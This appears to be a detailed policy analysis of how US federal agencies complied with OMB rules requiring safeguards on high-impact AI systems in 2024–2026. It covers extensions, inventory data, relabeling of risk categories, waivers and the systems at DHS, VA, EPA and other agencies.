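DHS published the fullest account of its decisions, and three of its cases could be mistaken for shutdowns. The first is the Hurricane Score, the algorithm for predicting absconding, which DHS kept after further bias tests. Hysen wrote that the algorithm had to comply before the deadline "or be shut down", so DHS did treat a shutdown as the consequence of noncompliance. The second is a covered use that DHS retired shortly after 1 December but had never deployed.

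The third is Fivecast ONYX, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within DHS, used to search social media and other public sources for information about people it was already investigating. ONYX lacked required safeguards, and DHS planned to stop using it in 2025. But Hysen attributed that decision to "budgetary constraints", and the tool had an extension until 1 December 2025. Without his explanation, anyone who later saw ONYX marked as retired might have thought the rule was the reason.

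### What happened to one extension

CBP used a second program, Babel, for the same kind of search, and DHS had not announced any plan to stop using it. Babel's history shows what happened to the extensions after the administration changed.

Babel did not meet the rule on 1 December 2024, but CBP kept using it under an extension. DHS still needed information from the vendors of its five extended systems about the data behind their models, their accuracy, and how to monitor their performance over time. The extension ran for the full year allowed, though Hysen expected all five systems to comply "much sooner than that".

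Seven weeks later, Trump revoked the Biden executive order. Brookings notes that this did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order. OMB's 2024 memorandum therefore remained formally in force. On 23 January, Trump ordered OMB to revise it within 60 days. He also told agencies to review actions taken under the Biden order and to provide "all available exemptions" from any that conflicted with his new policy until they could change them.

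On 6 February 2025, a VA governance manager wrote that OMB had just told the government's Chief AI Officers that it had "paused implementation" of the 2024 memorandum. The message is among the emails of VA's Chief AI Officer that the department released under the Freedom of Information Act (Worthington, 2025). The manager didn't specify whether the pause covered the duty to stop noncompliant systems, and thought that some work on safe AI should continue. If OMB had paused the whole memorandum, the shutdown rule was in operation for little more than two months.

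On 3 April 2025 Vought rescinded the memorandum. His instructions on terminating noncompliant AI don't mention the extensions that OMB had granted. The omission made little difference to CBP, because the requirement from which Babel had an extension was gone. CBP's new deadline fell 16 months after the original one. On 1 December 2025, when the extension would have run out, the OMB memoranda did not require CBP to do anything about Babel.

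Babel's later status is unclear. DHS's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a deployed, high-impact CBP tool that analyzes social media and other public sources. Its purpose is much the same as Babel's, but it has a different name and identification number, so it could be Babel, a replacement, or a separate product.

Work on safeguards did not necessarily end when the memorandum was replaced. In January Worthington told colleagues that he saw nothing VA should stop doing immediately. The day after the new memorandum came out, he summarized it as an instruction to keep doing the same things but "go faster". An agency with a half-finished impact assessment still had a reason to complete it, though it now had more time.

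### Orderly phasing-in, or a deadline that did not bind?

The extensions arguably worked as intended. OMB had given agencies eight months to apply a long list of new requirements to systems that were often years old, and vendors held some of the missing information. By mid-December, agencies had finished the main documents for most covered systems. At DHS, 24 of the 29 deployed systems complied on time by the department's own account, and it publicly named the other five. The deadline also led DHS to test the Hurricane Score for bias, which it might not have done otherwise. Shutting off hundreds of systems on one day, many of them in VA hospitals, could have done more harm than leaving them on for a few more months.

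The less favorable reading is that the deadline bound only the agencies that could meet it. The others could ask for more time, and OMB granted it so widely that the extensions are hard to call exceptional. OMB considered how disruptive a shutdown would be, so agencies had the strongest case for keeping the systems they depended on most. On this view, the rule encouraged agencies to do paperwork and testing, but an agency that fell behind had little reason to fear losing a system.

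The first reading fits the evidence up to December 2024 reasonably well, especially at DHS. But a phased-in rule must eventually apply in full, and this one was supposed to do so when the extensions ended. OMB had ruled out renewals, so by 1 December 2025 an agency with an unfinished system would have had to switch it off or find grounds for a waiver. Vought replaced the memorandum eight months before that date, and no agency had to make that choice.

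## What the 2025 inventory shows: missing safeguards and changed risk labels

The broadest public record of how agencies applied Vought's memorandum is the governmentwide inventory for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026. Agencies labeled 445 of its 3,611 entries high-impact and had already retired about 9 percent of all entries. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure alone does not show that agencies should have switched most of these systems off, because agencies first filed their answers months before the deadline and a missing answer is weak evidence of a missing safeguard.

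### How OMB put the list together

Agencies describe each use case by answering a standard set of questions, many of them multiple choice. For 2025, they had to submit their answers to OMB by 22 December and post the releasable ones online by 28 January 2026. OMB had wanted the lists online in early December but allowed more time because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* combines the lists that agencies posted. Some agencies posted late, including the Small Business Administration, which posted its first-ever list in March, FedScoop reported.

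Agencies supply all the answers themselves. OMB planned to check that submissions matched the required fields, but its instructions don't include comparing the answers with contracts or test results. Agencies also differ in what they count as a use case. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. GAO had already told fifteen agencies in 2023 to correct their lists.

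The inventory excludes most basic and applied research, as well as defense, intelligence and national security systems. Brookings adds that it doesn't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Trump set up in 2025. An agency may also withhold a use case if publishing it would conflict with the law, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

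*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA and none from the Justice Department. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that Justice described its own inventory as incomplete because of legal restrictions on sharing information, so the true number is uncertain but probably higher.

### Why the published totals disagree

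Brookings reports that the inventory grew by 69 percent in a year, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth at 105 percent. Both use the same 2025 total of 3,611 entries, but Government Executive compares it with OMB's first count for 2024, which was 1,757. Brookings uses the updated 2024 count of 2,133, which is a fairer comparison.

Even the 69 percent increase overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started listing research and development projects that it had previously left out. A spokesperson told FedScoop that NASA's strategy and actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the inventory grew by about 51 percent.

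The number of agencies also varies by source. Brookings counts 41 that reported use cases, while Government Executive refers to "56 submitting agencies". Neither explains the difference. One likely reason is that an agency can submit something to OMB without adding an entry to the main list. OMB required agencies that use no AI to notify it, and it collected everyday commercial uses, such as transcribing meetings, on a separate form. (The 2024 inventory also covered 41 agencies, but the membership changed, and nine agencies reported for the first time in 2025.)

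The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a third count, of 2,987 "active" uses at the 29 agencies that had posted inventories by early February. "Active" must include pilots and projects still in development, because agencies marked only 1,040 uses as deployed in OMB's complete file. The file also lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses. These four groups total 3,273, so 338 of the file's 3,611 entries have none of these labels.

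Agencies have to answer the safeguard questions only for deployed uses. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a high-impact identity-checking tool that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists as pre-deployment, although a contractor began using it in 2024, according to the same inventory entry. If the tool was in fact making decisions about real applicants, the pre-deployment label exempted HHS from safeguard questions it would otherwise have had to answer.

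### What a blank field can mean

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorts the answers about all 445 high-impact uses as follows:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
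| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

Only 37 entries record a finished impact assessment, so by the agencies' own account, at most 37 of the 445 uses could have had every safeguard in place. But the table includes high-impact uses in development and in pilots, for which agencies didn't have to answer. Brookings avoids this problem by looking only at deployed uses. However, its figure of 85 percent counts an answer of "in process" as missing information.

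The last column shows 317 or 318 blanks in every row, which suggests that agencies skipped the whole set of questions for the same 317 or so uses. If agencies had tested their tools but were slow to set up appeals, some rows would have many more blanks than others. Many of the skipped uses were presumably not deployed yet. For the rest, the blanks don't show which safeguards the systems lacked.

An earlier count also suggests that agencies had done more than they reported. Martorana wrote in January 2025 that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses. If she meant the 227 uses on OMB's December list, agencies had completed at least 182 assessments, roughly five times as many as the 2025 inventory records. Agencies may have retired some of those systems in the meantime, or decided that an assessment written under Young's rules needed more work to satisfy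 Vought's. They may also have had the documents and not reported them.

VA could account for much of the gap, since it has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that VA's 2025 entries gave less detail than its 2024 entries about how it was managing risks to veterans. She said VA might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but the missing detail made her much less confident.

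Even completed fields have problems, because OMB changed the questions between 2024 and 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares the two forms and shows that OMB first asked whether an agency had tested the AI in operational or real-world settings, then asked about testing before deployment. OMB also dropped the questions on extensions, on notice to the people affected, and on whether the AI can act without direct human involvement. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* says that agencies also no longer have to report whether people can opt out or whether a model performs worse for some demographic groups. Several of these cuts follow from the shorter list of safeguards in Vought's memo. Losing the question about human involvement matters more, because agencies often justify a lower risk label by saying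 that a human makes the decision.

The inventory also does not reliably show whether agencies complied by the 3 April 2026 deadline. When agencies posted their lists in January, they could lawfully answer "in progress" for a high-impact system in daily use. The same answer on 4 April would have meant that the agency needed a waiver or had to stop using the system. OMB told agencies to update their lists to reflect the deadline, and several did so around that time. OMB last updated its combined file on 14 April, while the Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* includes a spreadsheet dated 4 May. OMB's form has no field for the date an entry last changed, so readers cannot tell older answers from newer ones in its file.

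### Which uses lost their risk label

Comparing risk labels between 2024 and 2025 is difficult because several agencies, including HHS and the State Department, left identification numbers out of their 2025 lists. Brookings instead matched entries by agency and name, and found more than 1,000 that appeared in both years. Among these, agencies relabeled 175 uses from rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 to high-impact in 2025. Another 32 lost their high-risk status, and eight gained it.

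Brookings interprets this as a sign of some consistency between the two administrations, which seems right for the uses it could match. But those account for only 207 of the 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory. The other 144 have no counterpart under the same name in 2025. Agencies renamed some of them, and up to 17 others may have belonged to the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. An agency that shut down a noncompliant system should have kept it in the inventory as retired, but if it renamed or omitted the entry, the system would be among these 144.

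The 32 downgraded uses include nine law enforcement tools at Justice, some of which help triage threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. The eight upgraded uses include tools for health care billing and diagnosis. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision, as Brookings puts it. Vought's memo says "a principal basis", so any agency that actually applied the test in Brookings's wording used a narrower test than the memo sets.

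Brookings's method can miss changes that matter. HHS had four rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in 2024, and FedScoop found that none was labeled high-impact a year later. Two belonged to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for migrant children without their parents. One of these, built with the data company Palantir, extracts details about parents from the free-text notices that border officials send when they separate a family. HHS now says the tool is "narrowly focused" on extracting data and isn't a principal basis for any decision.

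The office's other tool handles "notices of concern", forms about the safety of children it has released. In 2024, HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which notices to deal with first. A very similar entry in 2025 has a new title and describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS did not answer FedScoop's detailed questions about its inventory. The office may have removed the ranking function, the riskiest part of the system, perhaps because of the prospect of extra safeguards. It may also have changed only the description.

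### The 110 uses that agencies ruled out

OMB's form has a separate answer for uses that are on Vought's list of presumed high-impact AI but that the agency has decided are not high-impact. Agencies gave this answer for 110 uses, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. These 110 are not included in the 445.

Many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI supports a decision a person makes on other grounds. This can be a good reason. A program that copies a name and date of birth from a scanned form into a database does not decide anything, and an agency that had to write an impact assessment for every such program would have less time to assess the dangerous ones. Some agencies also say they reached their conclusion after a real review. NASA told FedScoop that it had flagged three uses as potentially high-impact and concluded "after thorough assessment" that they did not qualify.

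Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, criticizes the principal-basis test as "extremely narrow". Friedler says it is hard to apply. She told FedScoop that high-impact AI usually informs a person's decision, and that it can be very difficult to tell how much the person relied on it. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. She also suspects that the current wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole.

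Friedler's alternative would be easier to apply, but it would also cover much trivial software, including the program that copies names from forms. Her criticism of the current test is more persuasive. A human signs off on nearly every government decision, so if that were enough to exclude a system, almost none would count as high-impact. An agency should have to explain what the human relies on apart from the AI. The Office of Refugee Resettlement receives hundreds of notices of concern each day, and HHS blames a staff shortage for the backlog. The extracted data is a convenience if caseworkers read each notice in full, but if they mostly read the extracted data, it is hard to see what else they would base their decisions on.

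The public explanations are too short to settle such questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that HHS's justifications are two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that outsiders can't check an agency's use of exceptions without fuller explanations.

Agencies also apply the test inconsistently. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labeled it high-impact. Within Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency withheld the high-impact label from uses that were not the "principal basis" for a decision, while the border agency kept the label on similar uses. Departments differ even more. VA labeled 59 percent of its uses high-impact and Justice 36 percent, but HHS labeled only two of its 447. Their work differs,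 but HHS runs health programs, and the definition of high-impact includes effects on human health.

Agencies probably reason this way in more than the 110 cases, because an official can also decide that a use was never on the list of those presumed high-impact. In 2024, HHS put a planned AI tool for scoring scholarship essays in a high-risk category, but it later did not mark the tool as presumed high-impact. The tool was still in development, so it didn't need the safeguards yet. At the Small Business Administration, managers and the inspector general disagree about whether a fraud-detection pilot is high-impact, and the agency had left the pilot off its inventory. The Commerce Department's inventory omitted the question of whether a use is high-impact.

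### OPM's conditions for hiring tools

OPM's August 2026 memo on hiring is more demanding than the short justifications in the inventory. OPM considers four AI uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. Supporting the evaluation of applicants is the contentious use because it includes screening résumés and recommending whom to reject.

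For applicants, the independent review that OPM relies on must cover the whole application package, and the official must justify the decision by citing the applicant's own documents. OPM says a tool is high-impact and needs the safeguards if officials in practice approve its output without looking at the underlying record, or if an official's written reason for rejecting someone merely restates the AI's. Even a tool that scores and ranks candidates can stay outside the high-impact category, as long as an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

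Anex-Ries objected to OPM's reading of the test but called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But the conditions depend on how people behave once the tool is running.

Suppose a hiring office reads every application at first but, under pressure to meet OPM's target of 80 days per hire, starts accepting the AI's recommendations. By OPM's reasoning, the tool has become high-impact even though the software hasn't changed. Ongoing monitoring and operator training would help the agency notice, but Vought's memo requires them only for tools already labeled high-impact. OPM partly fills this gap by calling for sampling to check the AI's accuracy. Its model form also commits the agency to reconsider the label if audits show that human review isn't working as documented,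 but agencies don't have to use the form.

OPM's memo does not bind agencies' decisions about labels either. OPM consulted OMB but states that its views "are not official OMB determinations", and that Vought's memo prevails if the two conflict. OPM's memo came out almost five months after the deadline, so it can't explain any label in the 2025 inventory. It could affect the next inventory, because OPM wrote it for agencies that had been treating all AI in hiring as high-impact. Some of them may now remove the label, and readers of the inventory could not tell whether those agencies' officials meet OPM's conditions.

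### Retired uses and the next inventory

The 314 retired entries may include uses that agencies shut down for noncompliance, but they provide little evidence either way. The form has no question about why a use ended, and agencies no longer have to answer the safeguard questions once they retire a use, so a reader usually can't check whether a safeguard was missing. The dates don't suggest that the April 2026 deadline prompted the retirements either, because agencies compiled these lists in late 2025, when they still had months to comply.

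*AI Use by the US Government*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier, 2026), mentions a retired State Department program that forecast mass killings of civilians as a way to help prevent conflicts. The department may have retired it because the forecasts were poor or because priorities changed. Noncompliance is an unlikely reason, because according to the essay the department had not classified the program as high-impact.

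Other uses disappear from the inventories without being labeled as retired. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one.

The 2026 inventory will be the first annual list compiled after the April deadline. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published instructions for it, though it may have circulated some internally. OMB sent the 2025 instructions around the government in June 2025 and still had not made them public when agencies began posting their lists, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

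## The second deadline, April 2026: what agencies did with systems that fell short

After 3 April 2026, an agency with a noncompliant high-impact system could no longer ask OMB for more time and had to either have a waiver or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Two, Labor and NASA, said they had stopped or removed uses that fell short, but neither named the uses. Other agencies reported that they had complied, relabeled their systems, or left gaps in place. FedScoop found one waiver.

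### What agencies had planned

Agencies had to publish new compliance plans by 30 September 2025, six months before the deadline. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found roughly 20 of these plans. It found neither a plan nor the AI strategy due at the same time for nine of the two dozen or so largest agencies.

Some of the plans describe in detail how an agency sorts its systems by risk. An Energy Department working group wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. The Transportation Department has a committee that advises on how systems affect rights and safety, and a database that tracks high-impact decisions, waivers and plans for reducing risk.

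Labor also planned for shutting systems down, which most agencies had neglected in 2024. *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (Kuppa, 2025) gave program offices three months to fix a noncompliant system. If they could not, the office of the Chief AI Officer (Mangala Kuppa's own post) would issue a binding order to discontinue it, with reasons. The plan therefore identifies who orders the stop and requires a document that could later prove it happened. But OMB's rule has no three-month grace period. Under Labor's plan, an office whose system was found noncompliant in March 2026 could have kept trying to fix it until June, two months after OMB's deadline.

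### The answers after the deadline

| Agency | Answer to FedScoop | Public inventory in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved to pre-deployment or retired |
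| State | Decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot now retired; two other high-impact uses with no appeal information |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use relabeled as not high-impact; one deployed high-impact use short of the requirements |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses relabeled as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Terminated nothing | No risk labels |
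| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None reported | No high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No update when FedScoop published |

These are 15 of the 28 agencies. FedScoop did not describe the other 13 individually, so its survey can't support an estimate of how many agencies complied.

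### Labor and NASA: stops without a named system

A Labor spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had no active noncompliant AI uses and that any use that fell short "has been paused or discontinued". This statement would be true even if Labor had never found a noncompliant system.

If Labor discontinued a use, its public list should probably still show it, because OMB requires agencies to keep discontinued uses on the list for one more year, marked as retired. The Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory* has 28 individual entries: 20 deployed, one pilot and seven in pre-deployment. None is marked retired. An earlier copy, also from 2026, has the same 28 uses with the same labels.

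Labor may have shut down a tool even though its inventory doesn't show it. OMB's form has no label for a paused system, so one of the seven pre-deployment entries could be a tool that Labor switched off. OMB also applies the "retired" label only to uses from the previous year's inventory, so Labor could have introduced and stopped a tool between two inventories without listing it. Still, Labor's claim fails all three parts of the test for a shutdown, because it doesn't identify a system, show that anyone was using it, or specify the missing safeguard. One of the written orders that Kuppa's plan calls for could include all three details, but Labor's main AI page links only to the plan, the strategy and the inventory.

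Labor had not published risk levels before April, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the high-impact label from anything. The only use it labels high-impact is a program that strips personal information out of text. Labor does not give the label to another deployed program, which extracts data from forms for continuing a benefit and picks out the cases that need human review. Whether that is right depends on whether a claims examiner also reads the forms the program doesn't pick out. If nobody does, the program may determine which claims a human ever looks at.

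A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had removed uses that didn't meet the requirements, which could mean that it took them out of service or only that it took them off its AI inventory. Many of them may never have been in service. FedScoop later reported that NASA updated the inventory on 14 May and still had more than 400 uses, the overwhelming majority of them pilots or in pre-deployment. NASA's *AI Inventory* page (2026) doesn't mention any removals.

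The requirements apply only to high-impact AI, and NASA had one high-impact use. Any other use it removed either had recently lost that label or fell outside the rule. The spokesperson said the remaining high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own entry listed no completed independent review. Vought's memo requires that review as part of the impact assessment, without the "when appropriate" qualifier attached to some other safeguards. If the system was deployed, NASA needed a waiver to keep using it, and FedScoop does not report one.

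### Veterans Affairs and State: systems that changed stage

VA's first 2025 inventory listed 367 AI uses, of which 138 were deployed and 72 retired, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In April, the department replaced it, without announcement, with a version that included the safeguard questions. VA answered them for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopy and breast exam results.

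A filled-in field can contain "in progress" as well as "yes". OMB's combined file, last updated on 14 April, records only 37 finished impact assessments across the government. If that file includes VA's new answers, at least 53 of the 90 systems had no finished assessment, and VA's claim that it complied is wrong. If OMB built the file from VA's older list, all 90 assessments could be finished.

The earlier version listed four more high-impact uses as deployed, but the new one listed them as in pre-deployment or retired. They are the best candidates for shutdowns among all the answers FedScoop collected, because VA had reported them in use, the rule covered them, and their status changed around the deadline, while the department was completing the paperwork for the rest. VA seems to have reviewed its deployed systems and pulled the ones it could not get ready.

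But VA didn't claim to have shut anything down, and FedScoop neither names the four systems nor explains the changes. A move back to pre-deployment could mean that hospital staff stopped using a tool until someone finished testing it, which is what the rule requires. It could also mean that someone corrected an entry for a tool that had never gone live. VA had already marked 72 uses as retired months before the deadline, so one or two more in April could be a coincidence. Comparing the two versions of VA's list would identify the four systems, but only internal records, such as usage logs or an order to stop, could establish why their entries changed.

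The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned none of its AI, but its new inventory lists a retired high-impact use that had been a pilot earlier in the year. Both can be true, since pilots are supposed to end and a spokesperson asked about noncompliance might not count one that ended as planned. A pilot that meets Vought's conditions is also exempt from the minimum practices. By State's account, then, it did not shut the pilot down under the rule.

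State's two other high-impact uses had met some of the requirements, but neither entry had information about an appeal process. Vought requires appeals only when appropriate, so this gap is easier to defend than NASA's. State could have explained why an appeal would not be appropriate.

### New labels at the Environmental Protection Agency and Energy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not finished checking its AI systems when the deadline passed. It told FedScoop that it was still "coordinating across internal offices to confirm the status" of its AI and would take any corrective action needed. On 7 April it posted an updated inventory that no longer classified an AI records management system as high-impact.

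That change was probably right. EPA's AI strategy (2025) describes a model that reads records and helps staff decide which retention schedule applies. If this is the same system, it is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone's rights or safety.

EPA's one deployed high-impact use is more serious. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) identifies it as a program that ranks large producers of hazardous waste for inspection, trained on their past compliance. A company that ranks high may face an inspection and then a penalty, while people living near a violator that ranks low may be exposed to its waste for longer. FedScoop reported that the program had not yet met all the requirements, but EPA still listed it as deployed in late April, and the agency's inventory page shows no waiver for it. EPA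 posted another version of its spreadsheet on 4 May, so it may have met the remaining requirements since then. Unless it had a waiver, though, it should have switched the program off until it met them.

EPA is also piloting BriefCam, software that picks out segments and still images from surveillance video for the agency's criminal investigators. This use is on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, but EPA determined that it is not high-impact. National Law Review describes the tool as highlighting footage for special agents to review, which is close to the reasoning other agencies gave in their 2025 inventories. This label needs a published explanation more than any of EPA's others, because agents can review only the footage that the software selects or that they have time to find themselves.

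Energy removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants. Removing it is reasonable for most of what people do with these products, such as drafting emails. But Energy labels whole products, so the change also covers any riskier use, such as comparing job applicants. Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions.

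I would not call any of these relabelings a clear abuse.

The records system and the office assistants probably never belonged in the high-impact category, and a deadline that prompts an agency to recheck its labels does some good. But each agency reclassified its software around the time it would otherwise have had to produce the safeguards, and kept using it.

### Agencies whose lists could not settle the question

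The General Services Administration (GSA) missed the January date for posting an inventory but had published one by April. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had not yet had to terminate any AI for noncompliance. Its inventory doesn't list risk levels, so readers can't check which systems the rule covered. GSA has at least one such system. In its AI strategy, it describes face matching on Login.gov, the shared sign-in service for federal websites, as a high-impact use that gets additional testing, human review and continuous monitoring.

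Some of the five departments that had posted no update had a lot to report. Justice had labeled 36 percent of its uses high-impact. Homeland Security later updated its list, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that it still falls short of the administration's own minimal standards. According to Thompson (2026) in *A Check-Up On HHS' Push To Implement AI Infrastructure*, Health and Human Services had announced a plan to comply by 3 April. Transportation already had the relevant information in one place, if its database works as its compliance plan describes.

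An agency that posted no update may still have complied, or even shut down a system. But OMB had told agencies to update their lists, as appropriate, to reflect the deadline, so failing to post an update is itself a lapse for a department with deployed high-impact systems.

Renamed tools will make later comparisons harder. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In response, Labor renamed its "Generative AI Assistant" the "Generative SI Assistant". Anyone who matches the next inventory to this one by name, as Brookings did with the last two, could mistake a renamed tool for one an agency has dropped.

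### The waiver at Los Alamos

FedScoop describes only one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratory. The tool searches documents for lessons learned from earlier work. In the field about independent review, the department reported that its Chief AI Officer had "waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB".

But the same entry labels the tool as not high-impact. Only high-impact tools need independent review, so there was nothing to waive. Energy may have granted the waiver first and changed the label later without clearing the old answers. Or there may never have been a waiver. OMB's question about independent review is multiple choice, so the wording at Los Alamos could be a standard answer that someone picked by mistake. FedScoop notes that a few other agencies mention a waiver as a possible option without using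 it.

If the waiver is real, its justification should be public. Waiver summaries were due on 3 April, but the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page links to two spreadsheets and has no separate summary. It is not obvious how an independent review of a document search tool could increase risk or impede critical operations, although a weapons laboratory might struggle to find a reviewer with the right security clearance.

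### Why there are so few waivers

The 2025 compliance plans gave little sign that waivers were coming. All but three of the roughly 20 plans covered the process for granting waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it planned to develop one. No agency reported approving a waiver. Labor, VA, the Export-Import Bank and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, said they had found no AI use that needed a waiver.

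Full compliance may explain this for some agencies, since an agency with every safeguard in place has nothing to waive. It doesn't explain EPA's case, because EPA's deployed high-impact program did not meet the requirements after the deadline, and it probably doesn't explain NASA's.

Agencies also had easier ways to avoid the requirements. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact takes much less work than a waiver, and EPA and Energy both changed high-impact labels in April. Moving a system to another stage, as VA did with four systems, also ends the duty to answer the safeguard questions.

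Agencies may also have granted waivers without publishing them. The AI or inventory pages of Labor, EPA and Energy have no waiver summaries, but this is weak evidence of secrecy, because OMB didn't require agencies with no waivers to say so. VA's inspector general, who keeps a separate AI inventory, did so anyway. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) states that the office had no high-impact determinations or waivers as of November 2025, and its compliance plan (VA OIG, 2025) adds that it had no process for granting waivers and did not intend to grant any. If every agency posted a similar statement, readers could tell whether an agency had no waivers or hadn't published them. OMB did require agencies to publish the number of waivers even for uses that they withhold from the public list.

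Easier alternatives probably account for more of the shortage than secrecy does. The NASA and EPA cases also suggest that an agency with an unfinished safeguard can keep the system running without asking for a waiver. Agencies have reason to do this because the grounds for a waiver are narrow and granting one would put the gap on record with OMB.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers may become more common as agencies refine their approach, and that they could indicate how risk management is really going. On that view, a rise in published waivers would be a mildly good sign, because agencies would be admitting to gaps they now leave unexplained. But a waiver policy can also be too generous. In October 2026 Homeland Security gave its Chief AI Officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain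 uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

### Shutdowns of the government, and two years' notice

Agencies had some reason to be late. NASA and Justice mentioned the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025 when FedScoop asked about their missing compliance plans. A later partial shutdown had also limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days by the time of FedScoop's April article.

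None of the agency statements that FedScoop quoted in April uses this excuse, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected it in advance. "People knew this deadline was coming up," he said. OMB seems to have taken a similar view, since it extended the deadline for agencies' inventories but not the 3 April deadline for the safeguards.

Anex-Ries argued that agencies had in effect had two years to prepare, because Vought kept many of the safeguards that Young first required in March 2024. When Vought's memo came out, Worthington, VA's Chief AI Officer, told colleagues that it "retains many of the same requirements as the old memo" in a slimmed-down form. An agency that had prepared for the first deadline would have done most of the work before the second.

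Agencies had slightly less than two years. OMB told them in February 2025 that it had paused the first memo, and it didn't issue the second for another eight weeks. Excluding that gap and the autumn shutdown, they had about 21 months. That should have been enough for NASA to get someone inside the agency to review its one high-impact system.

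## Homeland Security's systems before and after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted an AI inventory on 28 January 2026, nine weeks before the second deadline, and a revised one in July. The two lists are the closest public record of what happened to named systems across a shutdown deadline. Between the two lists, DHS retired four AI uses, three of them high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the lists and reports no stated reason for any of the retirements. Of the four, the most likely to have been shut down for noncompliance is a résumé screener that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used for less than six months. ICE still listed a face-matching app as deployed in July, although none of the app's safeguards had been finished in January.

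### What DHS listed in January

DHS's January list had 238 entries, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) covers only the active ones: 51 high-impact, 108 not high-impact, and 46 that OMB's memo presumes to be high-impact but DHS had decided were not. The other 33 had presumably been retired. DHS overrode that presumption nearly once for every high-impact use, compared with about once for every four across the government.

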